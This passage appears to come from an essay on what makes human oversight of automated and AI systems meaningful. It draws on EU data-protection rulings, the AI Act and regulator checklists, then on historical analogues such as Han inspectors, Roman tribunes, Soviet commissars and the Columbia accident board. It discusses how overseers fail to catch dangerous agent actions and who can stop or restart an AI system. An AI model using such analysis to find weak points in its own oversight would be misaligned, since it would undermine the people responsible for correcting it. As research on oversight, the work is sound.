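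The AEPD turns this into practical tests. The reviewer needs the power to alter the outcome. A prison officer who reviews an algorithm's prediction that an inmate will reoffend lacks that power if a judge decides on parole. The reviewer also needs enough training to dispute the result, so a health professional in the relevant specialty should review an automated diagnosis. Her employer must not put pressure on her, for example by limiting how many decisions she may dispute. She must be able to step in before the decision takes effect, which may be impossible if the decision keeps a passenger off a flight. She also needs enough time to review each case. Someone with 100 reports of 100 pages each to check in a working day would have to read about 21 pages a minute.

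Taken together, these tests cover all five components of authority, including standing, for which Sterz and colleagues had no condition.

### A lender and a credit score

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered who makes a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

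The CJEU held that calculating the credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. The CJEU also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to explain it.

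In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority but SCHUFA had much of the real authority, and the court attached legal duties to real authority.

The judgment concerns a score that one company supplies to another, and it doesn't specify how often a lender must depart from the score to count as deciding for itself. Such a threshold would be hard to set, for the same reason that a high approval rate is weak evidence of how well people supervise coding agents. If only one in 1,000 of a system's rejections is wrong, a perfect reviewer agrees with 99.9% of them, while a careless one agrees with all of them. As the system improves, it becomes harder to show from a reviewer's decisions that she is checking anything.

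### Two reviewers at Uber

In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's process for deactivating drivers' accounts over fraud included meaningful human intervention. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud by drivers, and a specialised team then investigated. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber could deactivate an account only if two members of the team agreed.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, at least for three of the four drivers. Uber's internal rules required the team to look at facts beyond the software's output. But BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber failed to explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers. Fountain Court (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not "much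 more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview with the driver before closing the account, which the court thought made it plausible that a person had really intervened. A second reviewer had not been enough to persuade the court. One likely reason for the difference is that an interview can produce information the software never had, while a second employee reading the same alert may add nothing. But the interview doesn't show that Uber's decision was correct.

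The court also ordered Uber to give drivers information about the automated decisions. The EU agency Eurofound records that Uber received a €584,000 penalty in October 2023 for failing to comply.

In a linked case, the court required Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers information complete enough for them to understand the reasons for a decision. The ruling built on the District Court's 2021 judgment against Ola, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first by a Dutch court to recognise a right to an explanation of a fully automated decision.

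Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the appeal court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. The Austrian regulator had ordered an explanation in 2020 for a decision that was only partly automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, an organisation that proves its reviewer had a meaningful role does not owe the person an explanation, even if the algorithm shaped the result. An overseer who is supposed to protect people can therefore leave them without this right.

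### How much competence is enough

The guidelines don't define "competence to change the decision", and the phrase could be read as a mild version of the parity view. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) pointed out that meaningful human input becomes very difficult if an organisation legitimately expects its system to outperform people. A reviewer who overrules such a system will usually be wrong, unless she has information the system lacks.

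The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, builds its advice around that exception. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), asks organisations whether their reviewers have, or could get, more information than the algorithm. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an amount look like fraud, and a person recognises the typing error at once. Neither reviewer needs to analyse thousands of records better than the algorithm does.

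Under the draft, reviewers should still understand the system fairly well. They should know which inputs matter most, how changing an input changes the output, and how often the algorithm is wrong. This is a much lower requirement than being able to do the system's job.

The same approach could help an engineer who is less capable than her coding agent. She may know that a seemingly unused table feeds the month-end invoices. But the approach won't help if the danger lies in code she can't follow. People can also lose confidence in what they know. The draft describes an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities but starts to doubt her judgment because an algorithm has given the applicant a 9. She can't justify her impression with anything as precise as that score.

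### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments. The provider, which develops the system, must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

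- understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

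| Component of authority | GDPR guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Right to decide | Authority to change the decision | Override or reverse the output (14(4)(d)); authority (26(2)) |
| Access | All relevant data | Monitor the system and interpret its output (14(4)(a) and (c)) |
| Competence to judge | Competence to change the decision | Understand its capacities and limitations (14(4)(a)); competence and training (26(2)) |
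| Practical power to stop | Not covered separately | Stop button or similar procedure (14(4)(e)) |
| Standing | Not spelled out, though the AEPD adds independence from pressure | "Necessary support" (26(2)), which the article doesn't define |

This is close to the backed-authority view, and standing is again the weakest part. The requirement of "necessary" competence also doesn't specify how large a capability gap is tolerable. A regulator could take it to mean enough knowledge to recognise a malfunction, or enough to redo the system's work. The first reading fits the text better, since Article 14 refers to understanding a system's limitations and detecting anomalies.

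Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces from a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

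None of these duties is in force yet. After the 2026 amendments, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Until then, no enforcement case can show what a regulator will accept as sufficient competence or authority.

Following the AI Act doesn't guarantee that a decision complies with the GDPR. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a provider and deployer can meet their duties on automation bias and on choosing an overseer, and the resulting decision can still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Telling a reviewer about automation bias doesn't establish that she made the decision. According to the paper, it is almost impossible to prove to an outsider that she did.

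### What evidence of authority looks like

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, suggests what such proof might include. The EDPS wrote it to help EU institutions assess themselves, and it isn't a formal test of compliance.

Some items concern the overseer's authority. Her task description should state explicitly that she may override the system. A formal mechanism should also give her "stop-the-line" authority, meaning she can halt the entire system without risk of reprisal if she suspects a systemic problem. These items are far more specific about her authority than either law.

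Other measures make it more likely that the overseer will use her powers well. Her employer should set a maximum workload for each shift and give her no other tasks while she is overseeing. More than one person should independently check decisions with serious consequences. Audits should cover a set share of past decisions, such as 10%, and the employer should periodically test how she decides without the system's help.

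An inspector could verify most of this from documents, but not whether an engineer notices a dangerous command. To test that, the checklist recommends planting anomalies and measuring how accurately and quickly overseers respond.

The EDPS recommends recording and analysing every override, but this could discourage overseers from overriding the system. Employment advisers in Poland rarely corrected the algorithm they used. According to the Dutch authority's draft, their handbook told them the system would record any change. A trainer had also warned staff that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. If an employer asks for reasons only when someone disagrees with the system, agreeing becomes the easier choice. The employer could avoid this by reviewing a random sample of approvals in the same way as overrides.

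The EDPS also warns against using oversight to make up for a system's flaws. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS advises in its checklist that the system stay out of use until its designers have fixed it.

### Rules that make bad systems acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Many of them allow a government to use an algorithm for important decisions as long as a person reviews the results. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions if those decisions receive "meaningful human review".

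Green starts from evidence on how people work with algorithms, most of which suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. If the review doesn't work, requiring it lets agencies use a faulty or unfair algorithm without fixing it. The public gets a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame the front-line employee who approved the decision.

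The UK's newer Data (Use and Access) Act may have a similar weakness. Its safeguards for automated decisions apply only if there is no "meaningful human involvement". *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that, because the phrase is vague, merely having a person present may be enough to avoid them. The paper recommends active, recorded human review for legally significant uses.

Green proposes making *institutional oversight*, rather than the individual reviewer, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they can do the job and that the algorithm improves their decisions. A welfare agency, for example, might have to show that caseworkers who see a risk score decide better than those who don't. The public would then review the justification, and the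 agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because the agency, rather than the caseworker, usually chooses the system. It would be harder to apply to a company whose coding agent changes every few weeks, since each update could make the evidence out of date. Green's criticism is also narrower than his paper's title may suggest, because he defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The evidence against that kind of review has little bearing on oversight by someone who can suspend the whole system after seeing a pattern of errors.

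In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) shares Green's concern that adding a person may not protect anyone, but she would keep individual review and improve it. She wants organisations to set qualifications and performance standards for reviewers, assess the reviewers and the algorithm together as one decision process, and tell people how much of a decision a human made.

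Whether this answers Green depends on how strictly regulators assess the reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The choice of test could matter a lot, because the professional testers in Anthropic's study might have done well on a checklist, yet most approved the dangerous command. If regulators required such experiments before deployment, Levitina's proposal would come close to the first stage of Green's.

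The legal scholar Johann Laux also accepts that overseers are unreliable. Democratic governments have long relied on institutions designed for officials who may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and Laux applies the same approach to AI oversight. Under what he calls "institutionalised distrust", the rules should assume that overseers are fallible and limit the damage when they fail. Requiring two people to verify a biometric match separately fits this idea, as does auditing a reviewer's past decisions.

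Laux's approach is compatible with giving overseers strong powers, because somebody would check how those powers were used. It also addresses the problem of overseers who approve everything, which protecting overseers who object can't do.

### Who can overrule a stop

Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a system that may present a serious enough risk, but it doesn't specify who inside the organisation makes that decision. It leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, so a deployer might authorise an engineer to stop an agent overnight and a director to restart it in the morning.

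The EDPS checklist partly fills this gap. It calls for a documented procedure to settle disagreements between overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence, with senior management as the last resort. That may be reasonable for a public body assessing benefit claims. But in a company that develops AI, the senior manager who reviews an engineer's decision to stop a system may also be responsible for the launch it delays, and so have the strongest reason to reverse it.

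A safety committee of the company's board could hear such disputes, since it ranks above the managers. But a committee that meets every few months can't halt a dangerous test in time, and it depends on managers to tell it what happened. It is better suited to deciding whether the company may release a model or resume a suspended test.

Outsiders could supply some of the missing independence. In September 2026, AI developers pledged to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company, and a White House accord that month provided for auditors. The AEPD's tests for a reviewer are useful for judging both arrangements. An evaluator inside the company may see problems early, but she has no authority over a release unless the company has agreed to wait for her approval. An auditor who reports afterwards can expose a bad decision but can't prevent it. A company that has only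 made a pledge may be able to withdraw an evaluator's access if her findings are inconvenient.

A company could give its overseers more power without giving any of them final authority. When an engineer stops an AI system, the company could keep it off until a named person outside the product team has examined the evidence and recorded reasons for restarting it. The engineer would need only enough knowledge to recognise that something might be wrong, and someone with more expertise and no stake in the launch would decide whether to restart the system.

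## Low-ranking inspectors who supervised powerful officials

The emperors of Han China (202 BC to AD 220) had junior inspectors report on the officials who ran the provinces, and the court decided how to respond. The Ming dynasty later had a similar system, and the Roman Republic let its tribunes block decisions themselves. These cases are the best historical support for the idea that overseers can rank well below the people they oversee. They are evidence about rank more than ability, because the inspectors were trained administrators much like the officials they inspected.

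### The Han inspectors

Officials appointed by the court governed the empire's *commanderies*, districts where they collected taxes, judged cases and commanded troops. *Between Heaven and Earth*, a study of Chinese officials in the Eastern Han, describes them as subordinates who answered to their superiors and as brokers for local interests. The court was often weeks of travel away and needed another source of information.

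In 106 BC the court divided the empire outside the capital district into thirteen circuits and appointed an inspector (*cishi*) to each, according to de Crespigny's *An Outline of the Local Administration of the Later Han Empire*. *Titles of Officials* explains that the inspectors checked the efficiency and honesty of the senior provincial administrators.

The Han dynasty ranked officials in *shi*, a measure of grain, though the figure only loosely matched an official's pay. An inspector ranked at 600 shi and the administrator of a commandery at 2,000. De Crespigny (1966), in *The Recruitment System of the Imperial Bureaucracy of Later Han*, adds that inspectors ranked below even some heads of prefectures, the units into which commanderies were divided. Inspectors could not give orders to any of these officials, but they reported misconduct directly to the capital.

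The court also limited what they could investigate. A handbook by the Han official Cai Zhi, which survives only in quotations, lists six matters. One concerned powerful families who held too much land and oppressed the weak. The other five concerned administrators who ignored edicts for private gain, punished people cruelly, promoted their favourites, let their sons abuse the family's position, or took bribes from local magnates. An inspector was not supposed to correct an administrator's ordinary decisions.

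An inspector could see a good deal because he toured his province and posted an assistant to each commandery. To limit local loyalties, the court never sent him to his native province, and he never posted an assistant to the assistant's own commandery. But he had a lot to watch, since by about AD 140 the average province contained around eight commanderies. De Crespigny's *Provinces and Commandery Units of Later Han* gives 118 counties and more than seven million people for the province of Yi alone.

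According to *The Administrative Structure of Later Han*, the inspector reported once a year, and only the central government could act on his findings. He relied on the emperor for enforcement, and a document the emperor had endorsed was normally enough to remove even the most powerful minister. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the inspector had no formal authority over an administrator but could have considerable real authority, because the court knew little about distant commanderies. The commanderies also sent their own annual reports and accounts, which the court could compare with the inspector's report.

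The arrangement was far from perfect even when the dynasty was strong. De Crespigny writes that administrators could dispute an inspector's authority and often defied it. If the court ignored a report or took too long to answer, the inspector could do little except write again.

The Han also used junior inspectors in the army. The colonels of the Northern Army, the professional troops stationed near the capital, ranked just below 2,000 shi, and *The Administrative Structure of Later Han* notes that the adjutant who inspected them ranked at 600 shi. The court made an exception for the capital province, where the people to be inspected included ministers and the emperor's relatives. Their supervisor, the Director of Retainers, ranked just below 2,000 shi himself. The court seems to have wanted a more senior inspector where the people being inspected were most powerful.

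### An argument about rank

In 8 BC two senior ministers, He Wu and Zhai Fangjin, objected to the system. According to the *Han shu*, the official history of the period, they argued that people of high rank should govern those of low rank, and that an inspector's rank was too low for his task. This was an early form of the parity view, applied to rank instead of ability. The court agreed and replaced the inspectors with governors (*mu*).

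Another senior official, Zhu Bo, persuaded the court to change back three years later. He argued that the low-ranking inspectors had worked hard because success brought a large reward, the prospect of becoming an administrator. Governors had already risen nearly as far as they could. He thought the ablest might still hope for a ministry, but the rest would protect themselves and let wrongdoing continue. His argument is plausible, although the same ambition could have made an inspector wary of offending the administrators he hoped to join.

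The court went on changing its mind, as the dates in de Crespigny's *Outline* show.

| Year | Head of a province | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 106 BC | Inspector | 600 shi |
| 8 BC | Governor | 2,000 shi |
| 5 BC | Inspector | Reduced again |
| 1 BC | Governor | 2,000 shi |
| AD 42 | Inspector | 600 shi |
| AD 188 | Governor in three provinces, inspector elsewhere | Governors had held ministerial rank |

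The best-known defence of the inspectors came much later, from Gu Yanwu (1613–1682). Demiańczuk's *Myśl polityczna i prawna Gu Yanwu* describes him as a Confucian scholar who criticised the government of his day and wanted to reform local administration. In his *Rizhilu* ("Record of Daily Knowledge"), Gu praised the Han for giving inspectors an important commission and great power despite their low rank and minor office. He believed this let high and low officials check each other.

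Gu's reasoning applies to both officials. An administrator had to take the inspector seriously because the inspector spoke for the emperor. The inspector could not easily take over the province because, without his commission, he was a minor official far from home. A high-ranking inspector might have frightened the administrators more, but the court would then have needed someone to supervise him.

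### The governors of 188

A large uprising, the Yellow Turban rebellion, broke out in 184, and disorder continued afterwards. In 188 Liu Yan, one of the nine ministers, argued that inspectors had too little authority to deal with it. He proposed replacing them with governors chosen from the ministers or the heads of the imperial secretariat. The court appointed three, including Liu Yan as governor of Yi.

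A governor had a minister's standing and could give orders, whereas an inspector could normally only report. The reform therefore strengthened the overseer, but it also put him in charge of running the province he watched and left nobody below the court with the job of reporting on him.

Liu Zhao, who annotated the dynasty's official history in the sixth century, blamed this change for the destruction of the Han. Liu Yan's career supports that view, since he soon cut Yi off from the court and ruled it as his own, and his son succeeded him in 194. But the other two governors appointed in 188 did not break away. Liu Yu, in the north-eastern province of You, stayed loyal until a rival general killed him in 193, and Huang Wan left his province to return to the court.

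De Crespigny gives a more balanced account. The governors made the provinces more unified, and these larger administrations tended to put down the small rebellions that had defied the government, but they often then became organised rivals to the central government. He also writes that the inspectors' prestige had been falling steadily as the court they served grew weaker, so keeping them would not have restored the old system.

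*The Administrative Structure of Later Han* reports that Emperor Ling began selling substantial offices in 178, and by the mid-180s was charging every official who took up a new post. An inspector's honest report about a corrupt administrator was less useful when the emperor had taken that administrator's money. In 189, after Ling's death, the general Dong Zhuo seized control of the court, leaving inspectors with no independent emperor to report to.

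Warlords then used both titles for their own purposes. In 191, according to de Crespigny, two rivals each named an inspector for the same province, and one chose his own son. These inspectors had the old title but answered to a warlord. The change of 188 gave ambitious men a better base for breaking away, but it probably hastened the empire's division more than it caused it.

It is also hard to tell whether higher rank or executive power did the damage, because the governors gained both at once. The Han had already separated the two in Jiaozhi, in the far south. The inspector there kept his low rank but carried a staff of authority that let him act on his own initiative, because the region was so distant. Ordinary inspectors could also raise troops across a province when a rebellion was too large for one commandery. The court could therefore have given inspectors more power in an emergency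 without making them governors, though a weak court might have struggled to take it back.

### The Ming regional inspectors

The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) recruited its regional inspectors from the Censorate, an agency that investigated officials and criticised policy. A regional inspector held grade 7a on a scale that ran from 1a down to 9b, while the senior administrators of a province held grade 2b. He could still impeach them in a memorial to the emperor without his own superiors' permission. Charles Hucker's *The Censorial System of Ming China* (1966) is a major study of the Censorate.

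The inspector spent about a year in a province, where he checked prisons and records, heard complaints and questioned officials. He had more power than most Han inspectors, since he could settle minor matters on the spot and had to refer only major ones to the throne. Gu Yanwu thought the one-year limit improved on Han practice. He wanted local officials to stay long enough to know their districts, but he feared that an inspector who stayed would make friends and stop enforcing the rules. The limit also meant that each new inspector had to learn about the province from the people he was inspecting.

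Hucker compares a fairly calm decade, 1424 to 1434, with the turbulent years from 1620 to 1627. The system could correct itself in the calmer period. In 1428, for example, the emperor removed the corrupt head of the Censorate, Liu Guan, and Liu's successor dismissed a number of its censors. In the 1620s, rival factions used impeachment against each other, and the eunuch Wei Zhongxian gained great influence over the emperor.

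Yang Lian, a senior member of the Censorate, accused Wei Zhongxian of 24 crimes in 1624. Yang lost his post, and the following year he died in prison after being tortured. His accusation failed because the emperor, who should have acted on it, trusted Wei, even though Wei's abuses were widely known. Wei fell only after that emperor died in 1627 and a new one took the throne.

Ming law also punished a censor's offences three degrees more severely than the same offences by other officials. That may have discouraged bribery, but it didn't protect honest censors. An inspector's imperial commission shielded him from the provincial officials he offended, but not from the emperor. Emperors ordered beatings for officials who opposed them, and more than a dozen died after a mass beating in 1524, during a dispute over the honours due to the emperor's late father.

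### The tribune's veto

Roman tribunes could block powerful officials without persuading a ruler to act. The plebeians, the citizens outside the old patrician families, elected ten of them each year. A tribune commanded no troops and governed no province, but he could veto a consul's action, a decree of the Senate or a proposed law. He did not have to prove that the measure was harmful or propose a better one.

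The plebeians enforced the tribunes' veto. They had sworn to protect their tribunes, and anyone who harmed one became an outlaw whom others could kill without punishment. So even a consul, who outranked the tribunes, could not safely push one aside.

A tribune could observe less than an inspector could. He had to use his veto in person, and his power ended about a mile outside Rome. He could hear citizens' complaints and follow public business in the city, but he could not easily find out what a governor was doing in Spain.

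The veto also worked against other tribunes. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to limit how much public land one person could hold and give the rest to poorer citizens. Another tribune, Marcus Octavius, vetoed the bill. According to Plutarch's life of Gracchus, Gracchus retaliated by using his own powers to halt public business, and finally asked the assembly to remove Octavius from office. The citizens voted in 35 groups called tribes. After 17 had voted for removal, Gracchus paused the vote and begged Octavius to give way. Octavius refused, the next tribe completed the majority, and the assembly then passed the land law.

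According to Plutarch, Gracchus argued that a tribune who worked against the people had given up his claim to their protection. This is reasonable if the office exists to serve them, but it leaves the veto weak against a popular majority. If the assembly could not remove a tribune, opponents could block any reform by winning over just one of the ten. The Romans had protected tribunes without settling who could decide that one was misusing his veto.

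Gracchus had weakened a protection that he soon needed himself. When he stood for a second term later that year, a group of senators and their followers beat him to death. The plebeians' oath could deter only people who feared the plebeians' revenge, and his attackers evidently did not fear it.

### Authority borrowed from a stronger party

These officials had little force of their own. The Chinese inspectors got their authority from the emperor, and the tribunes got theirs from the plebeians. This favours the backed-authority view over the parity view, at least for human officials. It is also hard to judge an inspector's real authority from his rank without knowing who is supposed to act on his word and whether that person is able and willing to do so.

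An overseer who relies on a powerful backer is weakest when the wrongdoer is the backer or one of the backer's favourites. The Han inspectors looked for administrators who served the emperor badly, and the emperor usually had good reason to want them exposed. Yang Lian had to ask his emperor to act against someone close to the emperor himself. A higher rank would hardly have helped Yang, since he was already far senior to a regional inspector.

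Low rank may still have been useful in itself, for the reasons Zhu Bo and Gu Yanwu gave, but we can't tell from these cases how useful it was. The Han inspectors also reported directly to the court, served away from home and had a short list of offences to look for, and any of these could explain much of their success. The histories mostly record officials who were caught and inspectors who came to harm, so we can't calculate what share of misconduct the inspectors found, or whether higher-ranking ones would have found more.

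## Divided command and independent safety authority

The Han inspectors and the Roman tribunes had far less power than the officials they watched. Other organisations have tried to make overseers and the people they oversee more equal. The Red Army gave political officers a veto over military commanders, and investigators of a space shuttle accident wanted the shuttle's managers to answer to engineers whom the managers could not overrule.

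### The commissar's signature

After the Russian Revolution of 1917, the new Red Army needed experienced commanders, and most of those available had served as officers under the tsar. The Bolsheviks did not trust these men, so during the Civil War they appointed political commissars to share command. A commander could not issue a military order without a commissar's signature. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars*, commissars held the same rank as the officers they watched and could countermand their orders or remove them.

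The commissars had equal rank with commanders and considerable power, but many had much less military training. This made disloyalty harder to recognise, because an officer might order a retreat either to betray his troops or to save them.

Soviet leaders abolished this system and brought it back twice. doc.surf's *Political commissar* covers the earlier changes, and decrees from 1940 and 1942 record two of the later ones.

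| Date | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Civil War | Commissars countersign commanders' orders |
| 1920s | Commanders who join the Communist Party can act as their own political officers, and others get a political assistant who ranks below them |
| May 1937 | Commissars return during Stalin's purges |
| August 1940 | Political deputies under the commander replace commissars |
| July 1941 | Commissars return after the German invasion |
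| October 1942 | Political deputies replace commissars again |

The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) called for "full unity of command". Less than a year later, the commissars returned. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Political Administration of the Red Army*, they had to strengthen the commander's authority while also keeping "rigid control" over whether the unit carried out the high command's orders. These duties were hard to combine, because a commissar who openly overruled the commander would have made it harder for the commander to lead.

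A commissar's countersignature can be worth requiring when treachery is common but not when it is rare. Suppose that 5% of orders are treacherous, each treacherous order does 100 units of damage, and commissars stop half of them. The countersignature then prevents an average of 2.5 units of damage per order (0.05 × 0.5 × 100). If delays and mistaken refusals do 1 unit of damage per order, the army gains. If only 1% of orders are treacherous, the countersignature prevents 0.5 units of damage per order and still causes 1, so the army loses.

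The decree that ended the system, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), gives much the same reasoning but no figures. According to the decree, the system grew out of distrust of the old officers, and the war had since proved their successors loyal, so keeping the commissars could become "a drag" on how the army managed its troops. The decree was also a wartime public tribute to the officers, so it is weak evidence of how loyal they were or how much harm the commissars had done.

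Other evidence that divided command harmed the military is also thin. World War 2 in Review (2025) describes the commissar of 1941 as a "second commander" and reports that General Konev asked Stalin to put political officers under the commanders because the arrangement was not working well. Eurasia Daily Monitor adds that many officers and men despised the commissars, and that the Soviet Union's enemies exploited this contempt.

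The timing of the defeats doesn't settle whether dual command weakened the Red Army. The army was under single command when Germany invaded in June 1941, so the commissars can't explain the disasters of the first weeks. The Soviet counter-offensive at Stalingrad began about six weeks after the decree of October 1942, but by then the army also had more experience and better supplies, and nobody can separate the effect of dual command from the effects of changes like these.

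The 1942 decree also ordered the army to move the commissars with the best military preparation into command posts, since they could do a commander's job. Any organisation that wants overseers as skilled as the people they watch will face the same competition for talent.

Soviet leaders now gave one person sole command of each unit below army level, but at army level and above they kept military councils that included political members throughout the war. That may have been a sensible compromise, since a disloyal army commander could do far more damage than a disloyal captain.

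### A lieutenant colonel at the Marne

A commissar could block an order because he was present when the commander gave it. Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch was not permanently posted with any of the generals he visited in September 1914, yet he ordered a German army to retreat.

Germany's armies were close to Paris, and a gap of about 50 kilometres had opened between the First and Second Armies on the right wing. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, was in Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from the First Army. Radio messages took eight to twelve hours to get through, according to *The Hentsch Inquiry* (Edmonds, 1922). On 8 September Moltke sent Hentsch, who headed an intelligence section, to visit five armies by car.

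That evening Hentsch met Karl von Bülow, who commanded the Second Army. According to Herwig's *The Marne, 1914*, Hentsch told Bülow that the First Army would have to pull back and that he had full power to order it to. Bülow announced his own army's retreat at 9:02 the next morning, after Hentsch had left and a pilot had reported five enemy columns advancing towards the gap. Hentsch then drove to the First Army and ordered it to retreat in the name of the Supreme Command. Its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, under whom Hentsch had once served, objected vigorously, but the army obeyed Hentsch.

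Custom is part of the explanation. HistoryNet reports that Moltke had let it be known before the war that he could send an officer to tell his generals his intentions. Edmonds adds that in the war of 1870–71, such officers could give orders in their chief's name if necessary. But Herwig points out that four emissaries Moltke had sent to a different army earlier in 1914 had no authority to direct its operations.

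Hentsch also knew things the generals did not. He had visited both armies three days earlier, while Bülow had no reports from the First Army's headquarters and made no effort to contact it. This knowledge gave a fairly junior officer a great deal of real authority, apart from his formal powers.

### What Moltke had authorised

Moltke gave Hentsch his instructions orally, and neither man made notes of their last conversation. There are at least three accounts of what Hentsch was authorized to do.

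| Account | When Hentsch could order a retreat |
|---|---|
| Hentsch's own statement | "In case of necessity", with full powers to issue orders for the Supreme Command |
| Official inquiry, 1917 | If the right wing had already begun to withdraw, in which case he was to direct the movement so that it closed the gap |
| Herwig's reconstruction | Most likely, if the First Army's situation made a withdrawal necessary |

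The inquiry cleared Hentsch because the Second Army had decided to retreat before he gave the First Army its order. It left open whether the retreat had been a good idea. Von Kluck (1920), who commanded the First Army, insisted in his memoirs that the central command had imposed the decision on him. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* concludes that Hentsch's authority to order a retreat is still unclear.

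The accounts differ mainly over whether Hentsch's power depended on an event that other people could check, as in the inquiry's version, or on his own judgment that the time for a retreat had come, as in the other two.

Even in the inquiry's version, Hentsch may have helped bring about the retreat that gave him the authority to order the First Army back, because he had told Bülow that the First Army could not hold. The inquiry called Bülow's decision independent, and Herwig also holds Bülow responsible, although he thinks the Second Army should have stood firm. But a condition doesn't limit an emissary's power much if he can help bring it about.

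On the drive to the front, Hentsch told a fellow officer that he regretted having no written orders and feared becoming the scapegoat. A rumour later spread in Germany that he had been condemned by a court martial and shot. He asked for an inquiry in 1914 and waited until 1917 for the result, and some senior officers remained unconvinced even then, according to *Peebles Profiles Episode XI*. Moltke could have protected him much better by taking a few minutes to write the order down.

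Hentsch's mission is good evidence that delegated authority can overcome a large difference in rank. But his colleagues considered him an outstanding, if pessimistic, analyst, so the mission has little bearing on whether an overseer can be effective while knowing much less than the people he overrules.

### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

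The Board found that safety staff were largely silent in the meetings about the foam strike, although NASA had told it that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. First officers in the airline accidents had similarly failed to challenge their captains' errors.

The Board blamed the organisation more than the individuals for this silence. The shuttle programme paid for its own safety services, and its budget affected how much it could "buy" from the space centres, so the jobs of safety experts depended on the managers they were supposed to check. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. Before a launch, he was expected to give an independent assessment of his own work.

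The engineers who investigated the foam strike also lacked access. They asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused because they saw no evidence of danger. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. The Board thought the managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

Independence would not have solved every problem. The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Neither the safety staff nor the programme's managers asked more experienced engineers for help. An independent safety officer who knew nothing about the model might have missed the mistake too.

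NASA had received similar warnings for years. After the Challenger accident of 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority, and safety work still depended on other programmes and centres for funding. GAO criticised this dependence in 1990, and the Board found the same problem 13 years later.

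### An authority over the rules

The Board recommended a separate technical engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check whether a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

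Control over waivers mattered because waivers had become common. The shuttle had 4,222 listed items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. A manager who wanted to fly with a known weakness would have to persuade someone who gained nothing from an early launch.

This arrangement avoids much of the commissars' problem. A commissar had to sign a commander's orders as they were issued, while the technical authority would mostly step in when a manager wanted to depart from a standard or launch a shuttle. Managers could run the rest of the programme without its approval.

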